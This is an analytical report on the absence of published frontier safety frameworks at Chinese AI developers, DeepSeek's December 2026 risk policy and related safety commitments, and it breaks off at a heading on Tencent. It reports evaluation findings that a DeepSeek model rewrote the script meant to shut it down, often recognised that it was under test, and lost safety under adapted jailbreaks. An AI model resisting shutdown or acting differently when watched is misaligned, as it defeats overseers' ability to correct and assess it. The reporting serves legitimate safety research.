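# The absence of published frontier safety frameworks at leading Chinese AI developers, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

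## What a frontier safety framework is and who the leading Chinese developers are

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models sets out which severe risks it tests for, how dangerous a model may become before the company must add protections or hold it back, and who decides. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. None of the twelve is Chinese. Nine are American or part of an American group, and the others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

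Several leading Chinese developers signed safety pledges in 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, signed an international pledge in Seoul in May. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed a domestic pledge issued in December by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. DeepSeek then published a 12-page summary of its risk policy online on 3 December 2026. This history raises the question of why companies that could build frontier models, and were willing to sign safety pledges, went so long without publishing a framework that would let others check whether they were keeping them.

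### The four working parts

A working frontier safety framework has four parts: named risks, capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger specified safeguards or a halt), the safeguards, and a rule about who may approve a release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) contains all four, and its treatment of cyberattacks is a short example.

The risk is that a model helps somebody prepare or carry out an attack. Google sets the threshold where that help adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google checks how close the model is to the threshold by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help cause severe harm. Google also sets a lower alert threshold so that a model does not reach the main threshold unnoticed between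 rounds of testing. Once a model reaches the main threshold, Google looks for security against theft of the model files and limits on what users can do with the model, such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Staff then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

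That phrase is the least detailed part of the document. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives. Reaching the threshold also does not automatically stop a release. When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can already do. Its reasoning is that a release adds little danger if an equally capable model with weaker protections is already public.

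OpenAI's experience with its Astra model in August 2026 illustrates what a framework does in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cyberattacks, one route to Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

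Anyone could compare these steps with the published rules and judge whether OpenAI had followed them. Outsiders can't do this for a company that has the same rules but doesn't publish them, even if it behaves just as well.

### What counts as published

A developer has a published framework if it has written and made public a document that ties levels of severe risk to release decisions. Several other things look similar but don't meet this definition.

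A model card is a document that a developer releases with one model to describe it, sometimes with safety results. It usually commits the company to nothing about the next model. A score on a bioweapons test also means little to an outsider who does not know what score would have stopped the release. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, relayed a report in the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the scope nor the timing of the evaluation was known. If the report was right, DeepSeek was testing for severe risks more than a year before it published any policy on them, so a developer with no published framework may still be testing for such risks.

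A signed pledge is at most a promise to write a framework. An internal policy may bind a company's staff, but the company can change or ignore it without outsiders noticing. DeepSeek's policy is a borderline case. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing risk, and it released a summary. The test applies to the summary, since that is the part outsiders can hold the company to.

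This is a fairly low bar, and some Western documents barely meet it, if they do at all. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting a release in nine. Cohere's and NVIDIA's had neither. Meeting the bar also doesn't show that the thresholds are sensible or that the company will stick to them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines, the levels of risk they had said they must not cross. A fair comparison therefore measures Chinese developers against the uneven frameworks Western companies have published, not against an ideal one.

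### The Seoul commitments

The international promise to publish frontier safety frameworks dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, stressed the companies' geographical spread. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen.

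AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, commits signatories to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit. That summit was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a little under nine months later. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them and give concrete examples. They also agree to describe what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

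A signatory reluctant to publish a framework could cite two passages in the commitments. The first limits them to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models trail the leaders by some months could argue that it has no such model. The second covers public reporting on how a company carries out its commitments. It lets companies withhold information if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should then share the details with trusted actors such as their home government. The promise to publish a framework has no such exception, so secrecy is a weak reason for not publishing one.

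The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets up no body to check compliance and no penalty for missing the deadline. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, as saying "I didn't see any mention of consequences". Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, welcomed the commitments in the British press release but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

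The deadline probably had some effect. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates version 2.0 to 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, and the British government last extended the list on 7 February 2025. But six of the original sixteen still had no framework on METR's list of December 2025, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral, a French company, to publish one. Only Zhipu is Chinese, so an explanation based solely on conditions in China would not account for the other five.

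American developers first published these frameworks voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and post it on their websites.

### Open weights and guardrails

Most of the Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not, and this difference changes what a framework has to do. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), or it can publish them as open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter.

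A company that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch for misuse. The reporter 刘 explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that downloaded weights do not include these safeguards and that the developer has less control over how others use the model once the weights are public.

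The guardrails can make a large difference to behaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 40% rate applies to anyone who runs the downloaded model without adding their own protections.

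Of the safeguards Google lists, monitoring, account moderation and user verification work only if a company controls users' access to the model. Safety training remains in the released weights, but Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards trained into a model. An open-weight developer can therefore rely much less on safeguards after release, and it cannot recall the files if a danger turns up later, so managing the risk depends almost entirely on the decision whether to publish the weights. A framework with a serious threshold would sometimes require such a company to withhold its weights, even though it is known for releasing them.

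### The nine developers

Nine companies make up the Chinese group. Five are specialist model developers (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun) and four are established internet groups.

| Developer | What it is | Models and open weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund | Releases its main models as open weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use |
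| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen models; opened Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026, but kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University | GLM models; opened its flagship GLM-4.5 in July 2025 |
| Moonshot | Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot | Opened Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai company | Launched its M4 flagship in December 2026; opened the earlier M2 in October 2025 |
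| StepFun | Shanghai start-up | Step models; opened Step 3 in July 2025 |
| Tencent | Owner of the messaging service WeChat | Hunyuan models; opened Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 |
| ByteDance | The company that created TikTok | Doubao chatbot and Seed models; has kept its flagships hosted, but opened the smaller Seed-OSS in August 2025 |
| Baidu | Search engine company | ERNIE models; opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 |

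All nine have released some open weights, but some depend on the practice more than others. It nearly defines DeepSeek, which reaffirmed it in the December policy. ByteDance and Baidu have large consumer services and less need of outside developers who download their models. New releases come quickly across the group. On 4 December 2026, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared alongside news of the Alibaba and MiniMax releases in the table.

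DeepSeek's standing in late 2026 is the easiest to document. Yicai reported in November that Chinese models had led a weekly count of model use for thirty weeks running, with DeepSeek at the top for five. At the end of the month, it reported that Chinese models' weekly use was nine times that of foreign models. Such counts reflect price as well as ability, so they are poor evidence of how close any model is to a dangerous threshold, but they do show that these companies' releases reach many people. Of the nine companies, the Future of Life Institute graded only three in July 2026. It gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- overall and DeepSeek an F, the same grade as the American company xAI and France's Mistral.

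## What the Chinese industry commitments of 2024 ask of signatories

DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, but not the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework. None of the six Chinese commitments requires signatories to publish such a framework, set capability thresholds or withhold a dangerous model.

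### Who wrote the commitments

The AIIA launched the commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wrote in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it had drafted the text and released it through the alliance. CAICT serves as the AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

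The link to the ministry gives the document more weight than an ordinary trade pledge. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that AIIA groups led by CAICT officials had produced recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge in 2019 and 2020. These became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to read an AIIA pledge as a preview of regulation, even though the pledge is voluntary and carries no penalties.

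The drafters also had foreign readers in mind. They issued the text in both Chinese and English, and the preamble calls such promises "key to earning the trust of the global community".

### Who signed

Seventeen companies signed at the launch, some under their legal names. Seven are among the nine leading developers: DeepSeek (as Beijing DeepQuest), Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax (as Shanghai Xiyu), Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine). The other ten were 01.AI, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile.

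Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading model developer. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so Moonshot and StepFun had not signed.

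Only three of the original 17 signatories also signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu, followed by MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The other 14, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed no commitment that required them to publish a framework.

### The six commitments

Commitment I comes closest to a frontier safety framework. In its English text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024), companies promise to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams and manage risk from development through deployment. They also promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines".

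A baseline is the document's closest equivalent to a capability threshold, but each company sets its own and decides which risks it covers. Companies make no commitment about what happens if a model fails to meet it. The Chinese wording is even looser, referring to baselines that fit "actual needs" (实际需求), and CAICT kept this clause when it revised the commitments in July 2025. Companies must also outline how they identify and reduce risks, but they may keep the outline private.

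The same commitment includes a promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This matters a good deal for companies that release their model weights openly, but the text doesn't specify which measures are appropriate or whether they could include withholding the weights.

Under Commitment II, companies agree to have experts attack their models in simulated misuse ("red-teaming") before each release or update. For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The listed priorities do not include biological weapons or cyberattacks, and companies do not promise to delay a release if the results are bad.

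What signatories mean by red-teaming is open to dispute, partly because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that the commitment should be read alongside a Chinese standard released in March 2025. Under that standard, developers test their services with at least 2,000 questions, and violations of "core socialist values" come first among its 31 risks. Ten of the 17 original signatories contributed to the standard.

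This makes it likely that companies would count their content-security tests towards Commitment II. It is weaker evidence of what the drafters intended, since the commitment mentions medicine and finance but not political content. The wording is broad enough that a company could satisfy the commitment with either kind of test.

Commitments III and IV are the most detailed, and they mostly cover conventional information security. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (tampering with training data to corrupt what a model learns), encrypt operational data and restrict access to it. They also promise to run regular penetration tests, in which security staff simulate break-ins, and to have a procedure for responding to incidents. Frontier safety frameworks usually cover security too, with the theft of model weights as a main concern. The Chinese text does not mention weights, although theft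 matters less to a developer that publishes them.

Under Commitment V, on transparency, companies agree to disclose their safety governance measures and give clear information about a model's capabilities, suitable fields of use and limitations. They should tell the public about potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". A reasonable model card and a page of terms would probably satisfy this commitment.

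In Commitment VI, companies promise to study the risks of "frontier" AI and share what they find. "Frontier" here refers to new applications, such as agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. The risks listed are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last phrase is the only one in the document that comes close to mentioning the loss of human control over an AI system.

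### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Domestic commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name a safety leader and set up specialist teams | Build internal structures for safety |
| Testing | Red-team before release or update, with priority for general ability and fields such as healthcare and finance | Red-team for severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define "realistic" baselines of the company's own choosing | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain the choice and give examples |
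| Halt | No promise | In the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model |
| Published framework | No promise beyond disclosing governance measures | Publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit |
| Information about models | Capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and potential risks | Capabilities and limitations |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on poisoning, encryption, access and penetration tests | Less detailed |
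| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" measures, left undefined | No specific clause |
| Research | Study the risks of agents and robots and share the findings | Study the risks of frontier models |

Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. This is persuasive for most rows of the table, but he overstates the resemblance on testing. He describes both documents as promises to look for severe threats, and Commitment II contains no such phrase.

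If Singer is right about the origin, the drafters knew about the Seoul text's thresholds and its promise to halt, and left both out. Neither was obscure. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported that Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, singled out the promise not to develop or deploy models with unmanageable risks, and noted that companies "from China and the UAE" had made it.

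Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to remind people of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. No drafter has confirmed this explanation.

Concordia AI described the difference more gently, writing that the Seoul text places greater emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. This is true but understates the difference, since the Chinese text has no thresholds for such risks. CAICT's January 2026 report summarized the Seoul commitments in one sentence as a promise to complete specified tests before release, without mentioning thresholds, halting or publication. A Chinese executive who knew the Seoul text only from that sentence could reasonably think that Commitment II already matched it.

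The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases. The open-source clause could have been the most important of these advances if the drafters had spelled it out.

### Keeping every commitment without a framework

A hypothetical developer has just trained a strong new model. It appoints a head of safety and a small team, and sets its baseline as a maximum rate of prohibited answers on a bank of test questions, which the model meets. Before launch, testers check the model's medical and legal advice, while engineers encrypt customer data and run penetration tests on the servers. The company publishes a model card with the usual warnings about errors, and its researchers publish a paper on bias in agents.

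One tester then finds that the model gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company can record the finding internally, add some safety training that users can remove, release the weights the following week, and still claim to have kept all six commitments.

The company decides what counts as an "appropriate" measure for an open-source project under Commitment I, and it has published no rule against which anyone could check its decision. A critic could reasonably object that releasing such a model is hardly appropriate and so broke the commitment. Withholding the model would have been far better behavior, but the company would still have had no published framework.

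DeepSeek has made at least one disclosure of this kind. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's account of how it prepares training data. DeepSeek wrote that it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe rights, and then combines algorithms with manual review to reduce bias. The Stanford assessors gave it credit for making the general methods and their purpose clear. The disclosure fits Commitments III and V well, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model would have to be for DeepSeek to withhold it.

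### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT, the institute behind the commitments, tried to put them into practice by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged signatories to share their methods of evaluating risk and, within months of the launch, referred them to two American frontier safety frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

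The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. By CAICT's count, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, an average of about 2.4 each across six commitments. The topics included team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT did not name the 18 companies in its report. Concordia AI described the entries as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices, with little detail about individual companies.

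So the disclosures are poor evidence of what any one developer does about severe risks. They do show that most signatories answered CAICT's request, and that risk baselines were among the things they described. A baseline for severe risks, with a consequence for crossing it, would have been a start on a frontier safety framework.

CAICT's January 2026 report gives a better idea of what signatories' safety work looks like, because it uses several of them as examples:

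- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and services.
- iFlytek audited the code of its training platform and tested its interfaces for unauthorised access.
- Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.
- Alibaba set compliance requirements for personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property.

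This work is useful, but none of it concerns whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In the same report, CAICT advises companies to define how much frontier risk they are willing to accept, which is close to asking for thresholds. It cites OpenAI as its example of a company that has done so, just after citing Alibaba as its example of ordinary compliance. If any of the 18 companies had disclosed comparable criteria six months earlier, CAICT would have had an obvious reason to cite that company.

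CAICT also acknowledged that developers struggle to turn abstract principles into working requirements, and that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. It added that in large companies, one business department often handles AI safety and has trouble getting the whole group to act. These points are fair, but they apply to American developers as well. The report describes checking whether the disclosures are true as future work, to be done through sandbox trials and cooperation with third parties.

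CAICT's priorities may have limited how hard it pressed companies on severe risks. In a separate report of November 2025, it ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it judged that the harm would be very great but was unlikely soon. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #24* that it was surprised the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

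### Whether DeepSeek stayed out of a second round

The commitments were revised in the same month. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", which would suggest that the company had backed away from its earlier promise. A published reply called this misleading. It said that the supposed second round was only an AIIA plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments.

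CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security news site Secrss, resolves most of the disagreement. On 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai conference, Yu Xiaohui presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state think tank on the information industry. They were acting for the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The announcement lists no company signatories and does not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Zhipu.

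AI Frontiers was therefore wrong to treat the absence as significant, at least judging by CAICT's text. The reply was wrong about the July document, which is a full pledge with seven commitments, written as a code of conduct. Only the end of the announcement resembles a work plan. There, CAICT promises to implement the new text with "signatory companies" (签署企业) through disclosure and testing.

That phrase does not make clear whether CAICT expected companies that had signed in December to follow the new text automatically. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts the 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 commitments and lists none for the July version. The five companies that joined around the time of the conference may have added to the confusion. DeepSeek would not have been among them, because it had signed seven months earlier.

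Signing the July text would not have committed DeepSeek to a framework. Concordia AI compared the versions and found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it defines neither term. It also drops the earlier references to agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers international exchange.

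Yu warned the same meeting that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the document he presented mentions none of them. It also still lacks thresholds, a promise to halt and a duty to publish. A Chinese model for all of these was available at the same conference, where Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk management framework for general-purpose AI developers, with red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks.

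## What each leading developer had published by December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, DeepSeek was the only one of the nine leading Chinese developers that had published a frontier safety framework, which it released on 3 December. The other eight had published at most narrower material, such as test results for a single model or descriptions of their security systems.

The Future of Life Institute checked DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu for a published framework, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For the other six companies, the last broad check was METR's list of December 2025, which included no Chinese developer. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed releases by all nine up to 15 September 2026, but it counted safety results for individual models, not company-wide policies. None of these checks covers a framework published in October 2026 or later.

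| Developer | Domestic commitments | Framework | Other safety documents | Last check for a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed December 2024 | Summary of risk policy, 3 December 2026 | Statement on training methods; safety evaluation in *Nature*, September 2025; commissioned outside assessment, November 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Alibaba | Signed December 2024 | None found | Some disclosure of how its models misbehave; misuse measures, reported December 2026 | 3 June 2026, by the Future of Life Institute |
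| Zhipu | Signed December 2024 | None found | Answers to the Institute's 2026 survey | 3 June 2026, by the Future of Life Institute |
| Moonshot | Not signed by January 2026 | None found | Misuse measures, reported December 2026 | December 2025, by METR |
| MiniMax | Signed December 2024 | None found | Any test results are among the 20 that SemiAnalysis counted for start-ups | December 2025, by METR |
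| StepFun | Not signed by January 2026 | None found | As for MiniMax | December 2025, by METR |
| Tencent | Signed December 2024 | None found | System card for its Hy4 model, 20 November 2026 | December 2025, by METR |
| ByteDance | Signed December 2024, through Volcano Engine | None found | Any test results are among the 11 that SemiAnalysis counted for large companies | December 2025, by METR |
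| Baidu | Signed December 2024 | None found | As for ByteDance | December 2025, by METR |

DeepSeek's summary qualifies as a framework because it ties permission to release a model to the model's level of risk. Yicai reported that an internal ethics committee must approve the open-weight release of any model in the upper two of DeepSeek's three risk tiers. The Future of Life Institute's July report was right that DeepSeek had no framework in June, but that finding is now out of date. For Alibaba and Zhipu, the June finding is still the latest.

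### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. One of the six areas was safety frameworks, which covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F. The Future of Life Institute told all three to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure".

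A company with no published framework can still get a D- for it, apparently because reviewers gave some credit for risk management that Chinese rules already require. The Institute said the ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than safety leadership by the companies.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek works under the same rules and failed. Zhipu had answered the Institute's survey and DeepSeek had not. The Institute also credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about how prone its models are to misalignment, or acting against what people intend. Either fact might explain the difference, but the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't determine the cause.

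The grades are also a poor guide to whether a company has published anything. The American company xAI had published a framework, but the reviewers considered it weak and gave the company a D, only one step above Zhipu and Alibaba, which had none.

All three Chinese companies received an F in the separate area of risk assessment. The reviewers looked at tests that companies had carried out, including dangerous-capability evaluations, rather than at promises. But they could see only public information and survey responses, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had returned the survey. A company could have tested thoroughly without disclosing it and still received an F.

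Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, an area that includes performance on standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy. Each got a C-, compared with Meta's D-, so the reviewers did not find that these companies neglected every area of safety. The worst grades were for severe risks and governance. DeepSeek did worse than the other two, and its overall grade had fallen from a D to an F since the previous edition in winter 2025.

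### Test results for 31 of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis published a much broader count in *Beijing will not pace the frontier* in October 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that the researchers reviewed 857 models the nine developers had released since 2021. They could match a published safety result to 31 of those models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1% of the total) had a result available at or before launch.

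The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 had some disclosure, but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

The figures also allow a comparison between the five start-ups (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun) and the four large companies:

| Group | Releases | With a matched safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
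| Large companies | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Large companies without Alibaba's many variants | 302 | 4 | 1.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups published results about three times as often as the large companies, although the large companies have far more money and staff. Removing the 238 Alibaba releases, as in the third row, lowers the large companies' rate, because those releases had seven results between them, a rate of 2.9%. The gap therefore isn't explained by Alibaba releasing its Qwen models in many sizes and versions, which it might reasonably not test separately.

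There are so few results that a single company could account for much of the gap. If one start-up had published results for a family of ten models, half of the group's total would come from that one decision. The comparison is good evidence that size and wealth have not led the large companies to publish more, but weak evidence that start-ups in general are more open.

The headline rate of 3.6% also needs careful interpretation, because the count starts in 2021, more than two years before any company published a frontier safety framework, and gives small or specialised models the same weight as flagships. Few people would expect a bioweapons test for every minor version of a model. Counting only each company's strongest model of 2026 would be more informative about severe risks, and the rate could well be higher.

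A safety result need not concern severe risks, since a benchmark for offensive language is also a safety evaluation. The share of releases with a published dangerous-capability evaluation is therefore at most 3.6%, and probably lower. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it does not by itself show that they publish less than American ones.

The timing is more troubling than the overall rate, because 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch. If a model has open weights, its developer can still warn users about a late result but can't recall the files they have downloaded.

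### DeepSeek's tests before its policy

SemiAnalysis's researchers acknowledged that companies could have tested their models privately. DeepSeek is the clearest example of why a lack of publication should be distinguished from a lack of testing, because there were several signs of its safety work before it published a policy.

*Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company's own statement, is the least informative of them. Stanford's assessors were already quoting it in 2025. In it, DeepSeek reports that it has internal risk management systems and carries out safety assessments and red-team tests, but gives no results or thresholds. The company lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse concerns, and adds that "the technology itself is neutral". The list omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the "safety assessments"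 may well have been ordinary content tests.

The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks internally. Such an evaluation would fill this gap, but DeepSeek published no results to confirm the report.

Firmer evidence appeared the same month, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model. In the supplement, DeepSeek reported the results of public and in-house safety tests of R1, including tests in many languages and against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It concluded that the model's built-in safety was moderate, roughly equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better once the company added its risk controls.

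This disclosure is substantive and unflattering, but it has two limits. First, tests of this kind mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much help it could give if it did not refuse. The difference matters for open weights because users can train the refusals away. Second, the paper came out eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025.

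DeepSeek's most substantial disclosure came in November 2026, shortly before the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, tested the company's flagship model on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and reported that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

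Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3 from Zhipu, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI. It judged V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected benchmarks and might make some sensitive tasks easier, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

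DeepSeek can reasonably argue from these findings that releasing the weights added little danger, since people could already download a more capable model. Google's framework allows for similar reasoning. The argument is weaker on safeguards. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, one of the two areas where Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without guardrails therefore loses the most protection in biology.

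Some of the results are less reliable than they look, and Concordia AI itself advised caution about them. It often found signs that the model recognised it was in a test, including on the shutdown benchmark, which affects the widely reported finding about rewritten shutdown scripts. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or might play along with what looks like a story about a rebellious machine.

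The testers also worked through the API, without access to the model's internals, so their results do not cover a user who downloads the weights and retrains the model to remove its safety training. Such retraining is close to the worst case for an open-weight developer.

V4 Pro's full version went live on 13 August 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *DeepSeek V4-Pro能力全球第二 Harness协同释放性价比* (2026). The site ranked it second in the world on a standard test of fixing software problems, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Concordia AI published its assessment 15 weeks later, on 26 November. Unless DeepSeek had seen earlier results in private, the assessment came too late to inform this release decision, though it could inform the next one.

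DeepSeek's December policy commits the company to publishing a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report "where appropriate" (适当情形下), according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The commitment on model cards is a step forward, but the one on technical reports is slightly weaker than DeepSeek's earlier statement, which described publishing a comprehensive report for each model. Outsiders have learned how DeepSeek builds its models mainly from those reports, so it would be a loss if they became rarer.

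### Tencent's measures for Hy4

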